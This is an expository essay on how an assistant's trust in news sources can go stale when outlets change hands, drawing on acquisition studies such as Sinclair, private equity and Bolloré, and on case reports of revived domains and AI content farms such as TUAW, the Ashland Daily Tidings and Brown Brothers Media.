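Models are worse at keeping track of how much evidence they have. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told nine models about past tosses of a coin and then showed them new tosses. They used how far the predictions moved to work out how many new tosses the old information was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones. When the models read the tosses as a list, the figure was between 20 and 53, depending on the model. When they read only the totals, it was between 9 and 151, and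 the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

An assistant whose notes show that a newspaper was right in 95 of 100 articles might therefore stop relying on that record after a few errors or keep relying on it through dozens. This extrapolates from an experiment with coins, which also suggests a remedy. When the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 in either form. The counts have to be right, since Li and colleagues found that the models followed a written count even when it was wrong. Ordinary software could keep the tally and apply the formula more reliably.

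The assistant would still have to use the result properly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers hardly any more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and newer and bigger models were no better at this. Stating the source's reliability may not be enough either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, each with a predicted answer and the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing among four options, or 0%, which should have led them to rule that answer out.

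## What happens to news content after an outlet changes hands

A rule for updating trust in an outlet after a sale needs an initial estimate of how likely the outlet is to get worse. Economists and political scientists have studied hundreds of acquisitions, mostly of American newspapers and television stations. Their results help with this estimate only in part, because they measured which subjects outlets cover, their political slant and how many journalists they employ, but not how often they get the facts right.

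### Separating a sale from the general decline

Suppose a newspaper has 40 reporters when an investor buys it and 30 three years later. It is tempting to blame the buyer for all ten lost jobs, but newspapers in general have been losing staff. If similar newspapers that nobody bought went from 40 reporters to 34 over the same years, six of the ten jobs would probably have gone anyway. Nearly all the studies reason this way, in what researchers call a difference-in-differences design:

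effect of the sale = (change at outlets with a new owner) − (change at similar outlets without one)

Here that gives −10 − (−6), or a loss of four reporters.

The design assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate if there had been no sales. That may be false, because buyers don't choose at random. Ewens, Gupta and Howell (2022), in *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership*, found that private equity firms tend to buy newspapers with relatively low circulation, which may have been in trouble already. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups were drifting apart before the sales. Ewens and colleagues also reran their analysis as if each purchase had happened five years earlier. The false dates produced no significant effects except a large fall in print circulation, so these newspapers were already losing print readers before they were bought.

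The design isolates the buyer's effect, but an assistant needs to account for the total change. If its opinion of the newspaper dates from before the sale, that opinion misses the loss of all ten reporters, not just the four attributed to the buyer. An equally old opinion of the newspapers that nobody bought misses the loss of six. An assistant that re-examined only the outlets with new owners would therefore miss much of the decline.

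### Television stations under three owners

Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the three largest owners of local television stations in the United States, has a reputation for conservative politics and for "must-run" segments, which it produces centrally and requires its stations to air. In September 2017 it took over the stations of a smaller company, Bonten Media Group. In a study published in 2019, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared the Bonten stations with others in the same local markets, using software to sort 7.4 million transcript segments from 743 stations into 15 topics.

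After the purchase, the share of coverage on national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly 25% of the average level, largely replacing coverage of local politics. Martin and McCrain measured slant by comparing the stations' wording with the phrases that Republicans and Democrats use in Congress. The Bonten stations leaned slightly left before the sale, then moved right by about one standard deviation. That is roughly the typical distance between a local station and the average one, though it is small by the standards of Congress.

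The owner probably had motives besides politics. An owner who cared only about helping Republicans would hardly have wanted more coverage of scandals around President Trump, yet it rose by about as much as coverage of foreign policy. National stories are also cheap, because every station in the group can air the same segment from one studio. If cost was the main reason, any large chain that buys a station should have much the same effect.

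*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) compares Sinclair's station purchases with those of its two main rivals, Nexstar and Gray, by counting how often newscasts mentioned places in the station's own area between 2013 and 2019. Newscasts averaged about 15 such mentions. A Sinclair purchase lowered the number by about 1.5, a Nexstar purchase raised it by 1 to 1.4, and a Gray purchase had no significant effect.

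The effects on coverage of local politicians were larger, at 20% to 40% of the average, and Sinclair and Nexstar again went in opposite directions. In an earlier draft with the same title, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) reported that the average station mentioned a local mayor about once in every eight newscasts. The effect they estimated for Sinclair would lower that to about one in twelve, and the effect for Nexstar would raise it to about one in six.

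A study that combined the three companies might have found that acquisitions barely affect local coverage, which would have been wrong for both Sinclair and Nexstar. The two companies buy similar stations, and the results hold when stations are compared within the same market, so the choice of stations doesn't explain the difference. Martin and colleagues suspect that the owners have different goals. Sinclair has a controlling family with openly conservative views, while Nexstar has no controlling shareholder and its political action committee divides its donations evenly between the parties. Nexstar may be counting on people who want local news to sit through more advertisements to get it. Both companies increased advertising, by 6.3% at Sinclair's stations and 3.9% at Nexstar's.

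Sinclair's effect also took time to develop. By the third year after a purchase, local mentions were down by about 18% of the average. The 2024 draft put the drop at 25%, so the exact figure is fairly uncertain. An assistant that found little change a few months after a sale and stopped checking would have missed the later decline.

### Newspapers bought by investors

Private equity funds buy companies, try to raise their value quickly and then sell them. Ewens and colleagues collected records on 1,610 American daily newspapers, 262 of which were owned by private equity funds at some point between 2001 and 2019. The table gives their main estimates of what changed after a purchase.

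| Outcome | Change under private equity |
|---|---|
| Share of articles about local government | Down 3.6 percentage points (11% of the average) |
| Share of articles about national politics | Up 1.3 percentage points (8% of the average) |
| Total number of articles | Down 17% |
| Reporters | Down 7% |
| Editors | Down 9% |
| Digital circulation | Up 44% |
| Chance of closing in a given year | Down 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 0.4% |

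The fall in editors is statistically strong, but the fall in reporters is only marginally significant. The rise in digital circulation is based on the small part of the sample with usable data. The researchers identified articles about local government by searching for terms such as "city council" and "zoning", so their count does not distinguish careful investigations from rewritten press releases.

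Ewens and colleagues estimate that about 11 more newspapers would have closed if those owned by private equity had closed at the same rate as the rest. The number is small, but a closed newspaper's web address can become a zombie site, and a thinner newspaper is clearly better for an assistant than that.

Peterson and Dunaway (2023), in *The New News Barons*, found deeper cuts. They used more than 13,000 pages of media directories to count the staff of 211 major newspapers from 2005 to 2022. A purchase by a hedge fund, private equity firm or similar investor reduced a newsroom by nine reporters and editors compared with newspapers under other owners, or 14% of the average staff. The estimate may be higher because Peterson and Dunaway looked at larger newspapers and included hedge funds, which Ewens and colleagues left out of their private equity group. Ewens and colleagues also counted staff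 differently, using LinkedIn profiles.

The cuts fell mainly on political reporters and on general assignment reporters, who cover whatever comes up. These reporters would have covered events such as school board meetings. By January 2022, investors controlled 55 of the 100 largest newspapers in the country, compared with one in 2005. A model trained mostly on older text about these newspapers would reflect what they were like under different owners.

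These comparisons don't show whether the disruption comes from investors in particular or from any change of owner. In *Profit Over Public Good*, Ewing (2026) documented 856 changes of ownership at daily newspapers between 2004 and 2020, just under half of them purchases by investors. Investors' purchases led to more stories about national politics and fewer about local politics than other purchases did.

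An earlier version of the study measured these changes at 288 newspapers. After an investor bought a newspaper, the share of articles about local politics fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 9.6%, and the share about national politics rose by about 0.9 points, from an average of 7.1%. After a purchase by anyone else, neither share changed detectably. The drop in local stories came after the sales, but the rise in national stories seems to have begun before them, so the new owners may not have caused all of that rise. Ewing also found declines in voters' knowledge and turnout, but cautioned that the effects were not large or robust on every measure.

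Even "investor" may be too broad a category. In the simple averages that Ewens and colleagues report, newspapers owned by private equity devoted the smallest share of their articles to local policy (32%), while those owned by other financial firms, such as pension funds, devoted the largest (46%). These averages don't show that the owners caused the difference, since different firms buy different newspapers. But the researchers also followed newspapers through changes of owner, and found that a move to family or independent ownership brought more local government coverage than a move to private equity.

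### Buyers with other aims

In 2018 the billionaire Patrick Soon-Shiong bought the Los Angeles Times and the San Diego Union-Tribune and promised to invest heavily in their newsrooms. *Billionaires and local news* (2024) compared the two newspapers' articles and tweets with those of other newspapers and found partial evidence that high-quality local journalism had increased. The data run only from 2017 to 2019, so they cover only the beginning of his ownership. An assistant that relied on this result in 2026 would again be relying on an outdated opinion of the newspapers.

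The French businessman Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ television group in 2015. Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022), in *Hosting Media Bias*, measured the share of airtime that the group's news channel, CNews, gave to guests from the radical right. That share roughly tripled, from 7.4% in 2013–14 to about 22% in 2019–20. The increase is far larger than anything in the American studies, though guest airtime is a different measure from the wording of a newscast.

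*Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, found that many journalists left after the takeover and that those who stayed largely adapted to the new editorial line. Salary records showed that their compliance cost the owner almost nothing. Across French broadcasting, outlet-level decisions explained three-quarters of the differences in political coverage, while journalists' own preferences explained little.

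A familiar presenter or byline is weak evidence that an outlet's politics have stayed the same. If a buyer keeps the staff, readers can reasonably expect the newsroom to still be able to do the work, but they learn less about what the owner will ask it to do.

### Why a loyal audience proves little

Audience figures are probably a poor warning that an outlet has got worse, because television viewers hardly seem to react. Martin and colleagues found no change in a station's news ratings after Sinclair bought it, and could rule out a fall as large as 2.7% of the average. Nexstar's stations, which had increased their local coverage, gained a few viewers at most.

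Martin and McCrain had found much the same at the Bonten stations, where the estimated loss was about 600 households per programme, too few to distinguish from zero. The later study, which covered several years, found no gradual loss of viewers. Martin and McCrain had thought one possible because stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than competitors in the same market, but Sinclair tends to buy stations whose news ratings are already low.

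Viewers may not know about the sale. A station usually keeps its presenters, schedule and branding, and the network's entertainment programmes continue. This is close to the assumption in Tadelis's model that customers can't see when a name is sold. Local news also comes bundled with weather, sport and crime, so people may keep watching for those even if they notice that coverage of the council has disappeared.

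A steady audience is therefore very weak evidence that local coverage is intact. Suppose ratings hold up after 98% of purchases that leave coverage intact and 95% of those that damage it. (These figures are invented, but they fit the weak response in the studies.) An assistant that saw a 30% chance of damage should lower it only to about 29% after learning that ratings had held up.

Growth is also weak evidence of an outlet's quality. Under private equity, digital circulation rose while newsrooms shrank and coverage of local government fell. None of these studies tested web traffic, search rankings or follower counts, but an assistant that used those as signs of quality would run the same risk of missing a decline.

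### Accuracy is the missing measurement

None of these studies checked whether the stories were true, and no study seems to compare an outlet's factual accuracy before and after a sale. This is probably because accuracy is harder to measure. A computer can count place names in millions of transcripts, but someone has to check a fair sample of stories against council minutes, court records and the people quoted in them. The checks would have to cover outlets with and without new owners, starting well before the sales. Research on investigative reporting comes a little closer to measuring accuracy, and Ewens and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found financial investors had little effect on such reporting.

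Having fewer editors could well lead to more mistakes, but coverage can shrink without accuracy falling, which is why Dong and colleagues score coverage and accuracy separately. A newspaper may even look more accurate after cuts if it replaces its own reporting with reliable agency copy.

Suppose 30 of every 100 articles in a newspaper are local and 90% of those are accurate, while the other 70 come from agencies and 98% of those are accurate. Overall, 95.6% of its articles are accurate. After a sale, 20 of every 100 articles are local and 85% of those are accurate, while the other 80 come from agencies and are as accurate as before. Overall accuracy barely changes, falling to 95.4%, but the share of local articles that are wrong rises from 10% to 15%. An assistant that kept one score for the whole newspaper would miss this decline, and would be most misled on local questions, for which it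 needs the newspaper most.

An outlet's slant can also change without its accuracy changing. A channel that triples one party's airtime may still report every vote correctly. Its choice of guests is a good reason to look for other views on who is to blame for a budget crisis, but a much weaker reason to doubt its figure for the deficit.

The studies do support expecting less coverage, which changes what an assistant should conclude when a newspaper has printed nothing. Suppose a user asks whether the school board has voted to close a school, and the assistant initially thinks a vote is as likely as not. If the newspaper would have reported 90% of such votes, finding no article lowers the probability to about 9%. If staff cuts mean that it now reports only 70% of them, finding no article lowers the probability only to about 23%. An assistant with an outdated opinion of the newspaper would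 therefore be too confident that nothing had happened, even though the newspaper hadn't published anything false.

Other outlets may not fill the gap. Ewens and colleagues found that after private equity firms bought newspapers, the share of people with no opinion of their representative in the US House rose by two percentage points, from an average of 18%, and turnout in county council elections fell. Martin and colleagues found no clear effect on political knowledge after purchases of television stations, probably because most markets have three or four stations that produce news and a purchase usually changes only one. If a town has only one newspaper, an assistant may have no other source of local news to retrieve.

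### Judging a sale by the buyer

The buyer's other outlets are a better guide to how an outlet's coverage will change than the sale itself. Different buyers have moved coverage in opposite directions, and some have barely changed it. Martin and McCrain found that after Sinclair bought the Bonten stations, they came to resemble the stations it already owned, so anyone who had watched those could have predicted the direction of the change.

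An assistant could turn a buyer's record into a starting probability with the formula Jøsang and Ismail use for sellers. If seven of a buyer's last ten purchases lost local coverage faster than comparable outlets, the chance that the next one will do so is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. If only one of the ten did, the chance is 17%. These are probabilities of thinner coverage, and an assistant shouldn't use them as probabilities that an article is false. A first-time buyer like Soon-Shiong has no such record, so the assistant would have to rely on what similar owners have done and be less certain of its estimate.

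Identifying the buyer can be difficult. Ewens and colleagues checked ownership changes by hand and still believe they undercounted private equity's newspapers, because funds hold them through layers of other companies. Many of these newspapers were never sold individually. Private equity acquired 168 newspapers in 56 deals, usually for a parent company, and the chains it then owned bought another 94. A newspaper can therefore come under a fund's control while the company named on its website stays the same, and an assistant that watched only for news of the newspaper's own sale would miss the change.

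## Documented cases of names that outlived what they stood for

The studies of ownership changes followed outlets that kept publishing under new management. They leave out names whose original organisation no longer existed, and their averages can't show what a reader or an assistant would have seen on the site. Case reports can show this, and journalists wrote nearly all of them, often because a former colleague had noticed something odd.

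### Web addresses bought for their past

The Hairpin, an American women's blog with a small, devoted readership, closed in 2018. Early in 2024, someone connected with the old blog told Kate Knibbs, a writer at Wired, that it was online again and full of generic posts about interpreting dreams. Knibbs emailed the address on the site, and the new owner, a Serbian DJ named Nebojša Vujinović, was eager to talk.

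Vujinović explained his method in a radio interview, On the Media's *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*. He buys old sites because finding an audience for a new one is hard. He gave the example of a restaurant that has closed but whose website the BBC and Forbes still link to. Google treats links from respected sites as a sign of quality, so whatever he puts at the restaurant's address has a better chance of reaching the first page of results. Every day he looks through domain auctions and buys up to ten names. He said he owned more than 2,000, and Knibbs confirmed at least a few dozen of them.

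In his example, the BBC would have linked to the restaurant because of its food, and the link stays up after the restaurant closes. Similarly, an assistant's opinion of a publisher can stay the same after the old staff leave.

His strangest purchase was probably the English-language web address of Apple Daily, a pro-democracy newspaper in Hong Kong that closed after the authorities froze its assets and arrested its founder, Jimmy Lai. Under the heading "World", the new site offered tips on healing, and elsewhere it listed birthday wishes for teachers. Former readers may well find this offensive, but it isn't very dangerous to an assistant, which is unlikely to retrieve any of it when answering a question about Hong Kong politics. A revived site can do more harm if it still covers its old subject.

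The Ashland Daily Tidings dated from 1876, and its web address went dead when its parent company, Rosebud Media, closed in 2023. A new site took over the name almost at once, covered local news and listed eight contributors. One of them, Joe Minihane, is a British journalist whose only visit to Oregon was a holiday in Portland. According to Haas, the site credited him with ten stories in his first month that would have required more than 1,200 miles of travel. Two other contributors were correspondents for the Daily Mail in London. Another two had worked as journalists in southern Oregon, so an assistant that looked up their bylines would have found real local journalists.

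The site also claimed that a company called Difference Media had acquired the paper in 2021. Difference Media promotes Christian music in Texas, and an official there told Haas that it owned no newspapers. Rosebud's former owner, Steve Saslow, had lawyers look for the real operators. The lawyers thought the operators were probably in China and not worth the cost of pursuing. The date the paper closed is also easy to get wrong. Haas's story originally gave it as 2023, but in the version on Ashland.news, Haas dates it to 2021, two years before the parent company closed.

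Bert Etling, the former editor, noticed the site soon after it appeared because his reporters recognised their own work on it. When Haas began contacting the listed contributors, more than half of their names disappeared from the page, and other names replaced them on existing stories. Google removed its advertisements from some pages, but the home page still carried them in December 2024.

The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) covered Apple from 2004 until AOL shut it down in 2015. In 2024, a Hong Kong advertising agency, Web Orange Limited, bought its web address. That July, the agency began using software to reword and post articles from current Apple news sites, as MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) describes. The agency hadn't bought TUAW's old articles, so it took copies from a public web archive and used software to rewrite thousands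 of them. According to 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles*, the agency listed dozens of the blog's real former journalists with AI-generated photographs and credited some of them with rewritten versions of other people's work.

An assistant can normally use an article's date to tell which reputation applies. A story that the real Tidings published in 2015 deserves the paper's old reputation, whoever owns the address now. Dates were not reliable on the revived TUAW because its archive had been rewritten, and articles that appeared to date from before the sale were new too. To see what the original blog had published, someone would need a copy saved before the sale.

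In *TUAW returns as a gross, zombie AI-generated garbage site*, Snell quotes the site's "About" page, where the owner described TUAW as a cornerstone of Apple journalism since 2004 but then admitted that Web Orange had acquired it in 2024 "without its original content". Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* notes that the page went on to claim that the site's "mission has been rejuvenated". A careful reader would have learned that the old publication had ended, but an assistant that skimmed the page for a founding date could have come away trusting the site more.

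Christina Warren, a former TUAW writer, publicised the site on the social network Mastodon within days. Web Orange then removed her name and those of other prominent writers but kept the articles, changing "Christina Warren" to "Mary Brown". This ended the impersonation but removed the easiest clue that something was wrong. MacRumors found TUAW's articles on the first page of search results beside those of legitimate sites. Several years earlier, Web Orange had bought the name of another Apple site, iLounge, and filled it with poor material.

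A web address can be worth reviving even if its old owner was disgraced. Cambridge Analytica was a political data firm that improperly harvested the Facebook data of tens of millions of people and closed in 2018. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Cambridge Analytica's Website Is Now an AI Slop Farm*, found that the firm's old address now hosted a site called CA Privacy Watch, which ran heavily plagiarised articles and had used at least one invented writer. The scandal presumably left many links to the address. Links and mentions measure attention, so a system that counts them can give a notorious site too much trust.

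Some readers also keep visiting a site out of habit. Three months after the technology site Gigaom closed in 2015, it still drew about 80,000 page views a day (Fortune, 2015). Haas puts display advertising income at a few dollars per thousand appearances. At $3 and one advertisement per page, Gigaom's leftover traffic would have earned $240 a day without any new articles. Fortune estimated that Gigaom's buyer had paid less than $1 million for the whole site. Someone who bought an address with that much traffic at auction for, say, $5,000 would have recovered the money in three weeks.

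### Working publications filled with machine-written text

When a publication closes and later reappears, a careful checker can find the gap in its publishing record, but there may be no gap if the owner sells it while it is still running.

Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian brothers, bought publications of this kind, with established specialities such as parenting advice or business news. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the technology news site Futurism (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), describes how the company flooded them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across its network, to attract readers through Google. The company had started with sites the brothers founded. It bought more publications as it automated the work, according to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

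Futurism listed Silicon Canals, a Dutch site about European start-ups, among Brown Brothers Media's content mills ten months after the company announced that it had bought the site. In the announcement, in November 2025, Brown Brothers Media said it expected the site's brand and editorial focus to continue uninterrupted under the same editor-in-chief, Rahul Raj. The founder, Remco Janssen, praised the buyer's commitment to independent technology journalism. An assistant that read this at the time would have had good reason to lower its trust only slightly, because a buyer who keeps the editor is usually less worrying than one who doesn't.

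An announcement like this is weak evidence because an honest buyer and a dishonest one would write nearly the same thing, and the seller also has an interest in making the sale look good. The buyer's earlier purchases are more informative. By November 2025 they included DMNews and VegOut, a magazine about vegan food. If both had already declined, the formula that Jøsang and Ismail use for sellers would have given Silicon Canals a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, chance of declining too. But an assistant could only have used that record if someone had compiled it, and Futurism's investigation did not appear until ten months later.

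DMNews began as a trade paper for direct marketers, but in 2025, when Brown Brothers Media announced its purchase of the publication, it called DMNews a leading platform for self-improvement and lifestyle content. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded VegOut and sold it in the summer of 2025, complained that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website", according to AV Club's *Read This*. But Brown Brothers Media reported in its *Company News* that VegOut passed 100 million readers in 2025, and presented this as a sign of readers' trust.

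At Space Daily, a space news site more than thirty years old, the new owner also invented expert authors. Tangermann (2026) investigated two of them in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*. The site described "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and "Dr. James Whitfield" as a medical researcher at the European Space Agency. The European agency confirmed that it had no record of employing Whitfield, and NASA declined to comment. An assistant that judged articles by their authors' credentials would have trusted their articles more than an honest one by a reporter with no doctorate.

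The company admitted part of this. It told Futurism that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines that didn't identify real people, some with false credentials, and that this "was wrong". It said it had stopped in May, begun removing or correcting the articles, and published editorial standards for each site. Tangermann found that Space Daily was still publishing nonsense in September. Futurism also reported that the company deleted huge numbers of articles after reporters started asking questions, which could have been part of the promised review or an attempt to hide evidence.

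Written standards are poor evidence too. Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines* state that pen names belong to real members of its team and that the company does not invent personas or attach false credentials. The guidelines are undated and may describe only its practice since May. But the company's news page lists a post promising "transparent authorship" below its review of 2025, so it seems to have made that promise while the false bylines were still in use. An assistant that trusted sites more for having a corrections policy and a statement on authorship would have trusted Brown Brothers Media more because it had both.

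Harrison Dupré and Christian report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that by 30 September 2026, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared, the company had stopped publishing across its network, at least for the time being. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google, and its sites had often appeared at the top of Google News's personalised page. Google gave them only a generic comment during their reporting. In early October, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek summary of Futurism's coverage, the sites had vanished from Google News, and even a search for their exact names no longer found them. Until then, the sites' high position in Google's results would have seemed to confirm an assistant's outdated opinion of them.

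A publication can also decline in stages under several owners. Quartz, a business news site, was already running AI-generated articles under G/O Media, which sold it to the software company Redbrick in April 2025. In October 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one person with a background in digital marketing was producing most of the site, at more than 50 stories a day, which leaves less than ten minutes per story in an eight-hour day. An assistant could check for this by counting the articles under each name, without knowing anything about the owner. The same check would have worked on the Tidings' outdoors reporter, but not on a company that spread its articles across many invented writers.

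In *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (2026), Waugh describes an AI-generated "ghost" reporter as a tactic of firms that practise "parasite SEO", which means using an established site's search ranking to promote unrelated material. A dismissed journalist's name can stay on a site in this way, so a familiar byline doesn't prove that the person still works there.

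Buyers may also hide who they are. In 2024, G/O Media sold the sports site Deadspin to a company called Lineup Publishing, and no person came forward as its owner. Two journalists found a man's name in a file on the site and an internet address that suggested links to online gambling. 404 Media then pressed the man and G/O Media until Lineup confirmed the new ownership. An ordinary search for the owner would have found only the company's name.

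### Political control, and two accounts of it

Political takeovers often leave real journalists in place and rarely produce anything as easy to disprove as an invented engineer. They are also slower, which makes it hard to tell when the source changed.

Origo was one of Hungary's most-read news sites and belonged to Magyar Telekom, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. In June 2014 its editor-in-chief, Gergő Sáling, left shortly after the site had reported on expensive foreign trips by János Lázár, a senior aide to the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Magyar Telekom denied political pressure and said Sáling had left by mutual agreement. Many of his colleagues didn't believe this and resigned, and some later founded the investigative site Direkt36.

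Magyar Telekom completed the sale of Origo to a Hungarian company, New Wave Media, in early 2016. In late 2018 Origo joined the Central European Press and Media Foundation, to which friendly owners donated more than 400 pro-government outlets. Critics saw the foundation as a propaganda machine. Its defenders argued that Hungarian media had long leaned left and that the foundation restored some balance. Origo kept its name, web address and mix of news, sport and entertainment throughout.

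An assistant that watched only for sales would have dated the change at Origo to 2016, about a year and a half after the departures. The resignations were the better signal because a company can give an innocent reason for replacing one editor, but that reason is harder to believe when many journalists give up their salaries rather than accept it. Resignations don't measure accuracy either, and people sometimes leave over pay or personal quarrels. They would still justify raising the assistant's estimate of the chance that political stories had changed.

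Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, changed suddenly in March 2025, when President Trump ordered its parent agency to shrink to the legal minimum. Within a day, nearly all of VOA's roughly 1,300 staff were on leave. The White House accused the broadcaster of spreading radical propaganda at taxpayers' expense, and Kari Lake, Trump's adviser at the parent agency, said the agency was too corrupt and wasteful to save. VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, said the order had silenced the broadcaster for the first time in 83 years, and press freedom groups warned that Russian and Chinese state media would gain from its absence. After court rulings, a much smaller service resumed in a few languages.

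The first change at VOA was that its site stopped carrying new articles. Its old ones were as accurate as before, but from the following day an assistant would have been wrong to assume that nothing had happened because VOA hadn't reported it. Later, slant became a concern too. In May 2025 Lake announced that One America News, a network strongly supportive of Trump, would supply VOA with news reports. Supporters could answer that a government broadcaster ought to reflect the elected government, while critics pointed to the law that requires VOA's news to be accurate, objective and comprehensive. Whichever side is right, the people producing the news had changed, so reports from before and after March 2025 need separate ratings.

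### Official and scholarly names

People trust a public health agency partly because it speaks for a large body of research. For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its autism and vaccines page that studies had found no link between the two. On 19 November 2025, it replaced this with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC left the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", on the page with an asterisk, and explained in a note that it had done so because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee.

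The health department said it was updating the page to reflect high-quality science, but no new research had prompted the change. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told The New York Times that he had ordered it himself. Paediatricians' organisations and former CDC officials objected that many large studies had looked for a link and found none. They also pointed out that no study can rule out every conceivable effect, so hardly any safety claim would count as evidence-based under the new standard.

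This case goes against the usual advice about outdated knowledge. An assistant that relied on what it had learned before November 2025 would have given a better answer than one that fetched the current page and deferred to the agency that published it. The rules "prefer the newest version" and "prefer government sources" both fail here. It helps to compare the page with the studies themselves and with other health authorities, and to ask what evidence could explain the new wording. An assistant should probably follow an agency that reverses its position and cites a large new trial, but a reversal that cites nothing new is mainly evidence about the agency.

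The effect on other CDC pages is harder to judge. The change came from the top of the health department and concerned a subject Kennedy had campaigned on for years. That is a reason to re-examine the agency's other vaccine pages, but a much weaker reason to doubt its flu case counts.

Strangers can also take over part of a trusted web address while the institution carries on as before. 404 Media found AI-written spam, much of it pornographic, on web addresses belonging to the chip company Nvidia, Stanford University, the broadcaster NPR and vaccines.gov. The Nvidia pages went offline less than two hours after a reporter asked about them, and the company said it had nothing to do with the site. An assistant that trusted every page under a government or university address equally would have trusted the spam on the vaccines.gov and Stanford addresses. The pages' subjects made them easy to recognise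 as spam, but false medical advice at the same addresses would have been much harder to spot.

Databases such as Scopus and Web of Science formally certify a journal's reputation by vetting it before listing it, and universities use the listings to decide which publications count. In *Invasion of the journal snatchers* (2025), Alberto Martín-Martín and Emilio Delgado López-Cózar reported that recently founded companies with little history in publishing had bought at least 36 listed journals. The titles and listings carried over to the new owners, but the journals commonly introduced or raised author fees after the sales, and many published far more papers.

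The incentive is close to the one in Mailath and Samuelson's model, in which an inept buyer pays for a high reputation and uses it up. Authors pay the journal's fees because it is listed, and it can keep collecting them until the database removes it. Checking whether a journal is still listed may not correct an assistant's outdated memory, because the listing rests partly on the editors and reviewing standards the journal had when the database last examined it. A sudden rise in the number of papers the journal publishes is a more current sign, and anyone can count them.

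### Names that changed for the better

The Onion, an American satirical publication that began as a newspaper in 1988, had several owners before a group including the software entrepreneur Jeff Lawson bought it in 2024. The documentary maker Dale Beran told Bauder (2024), in *Fighting conspiracy theories with comedy?*, that the publication felt as if it had been given new life. This is one person's impression, and improvement in satire can't be measured by accuracy.

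In November 2024 The Onion won a bankruptcy auction for Infowars, the site on which Alex Jones had falsely claimed that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. It planned to reopen the site as a parody of conspiracy theorists, with the support of victims' families. Many outlets reported the purchase as complete, though Bauder noted that a judge had ordered a hearing on the auction. The next month the judge rejected the sale because the auction was flawed, and Jones kept broadcasting while the legal fight over the site continued.

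An assistant trained on many of November's headlines but few of December's might have believed that Infowars was now a comedy site and presented Jones's claims as jokes. A planned change of ownership is only a reason to check who controls a site, and an assistant should apply a new rating only from the date control passes.

The Infowars parody would also have been difficult to rate if it had gone ahead. Nearly everything on the old site deserved distrust, and nearly everything on the new one would also have been false, but deliberately and for an audience that knew it was a joke. A single reliability score would have stayed low and would not have shown the change. It would have been more useful to correct the assistant's description of the site's purpose.

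Game Informer, an American video game magazine, is a better example of a recovery. Its owner, the retailer GameStop, closed it in August 2024 and took its website down. The magazine returned in spring 2025 after the games company Gunzilla Games acquired it, according to Detailed, a search marketing site that keeps a list of such deals. Its former staff came back with it.

Game Informer and TUAW were both well-loved technology titles that closed, changed hands and reappeared with familiar names on their articles. Game Informer's writers said publicly that they were back, whereas Warren said she wasn't. An assistant that treated every revival as a zombie site would therefore have wrongly rejected Game Informer. Statements that writers make elsewhere, on accounts they controlled before the sale, are much better evidence than the names on the site, because a new owner can put anyone's name on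 an article but can't easily make that person confirm it.

Game Informer now belongs to Gunzilla, a company that makes games, so an assistant has reason to be careful with its reviews of Gunzilla's products, even if the rest of its coverage is as good as it used to be.

### How long the changes went unreported, and how common they are

The table compares how long the press took to report each change, counted from the sale or the new site's appearance. Where the decline came later than that, the true delay was shorter.

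| Name | Starting point | Press report | Delay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUAW | First machine-written posts, July 2024 | July 2024 | A few days |
| CDC page on autism | New wording, November 2025 | November 2025 | About a day |
| Silicon Canals | Sale announced, November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 months |
| VegOut | Sale, summer 2025 | September 2026 | About 15 months |
| Ashland Daily Tidings | New site, 2023 | December 2024 | Nearly 2 years |

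The cases reported quickly involved a page that thousands of doctors and journalists follow and a blog whose former writers had large audiences. The Tidings had only a small local newsroom to speak up for it. Etling noticed early, but the wider public didn't hear about it for a long time. An assistant that waits for press reports would therefore be more reliable about famous sources than about local and specialist ones.

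Even these delays are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only changes that somebody discovered. A site that changed in 2022 without anyone noticing yet would be missing, because there would be no press report to list in the third column.

These cases can't provide the starting probability that the change-point calculation needs, because reporters choose striking stories and are less likely to cover a buyer who keeps the staff and pays the bills. Detailed's list for 2024 and 2025 includes the sales of PCWorld, Modern Farmer, Jalopnik and Quartz. It doesn't record what happened to their articles afterwards, and the lack of a scandal about a title proves little either way.

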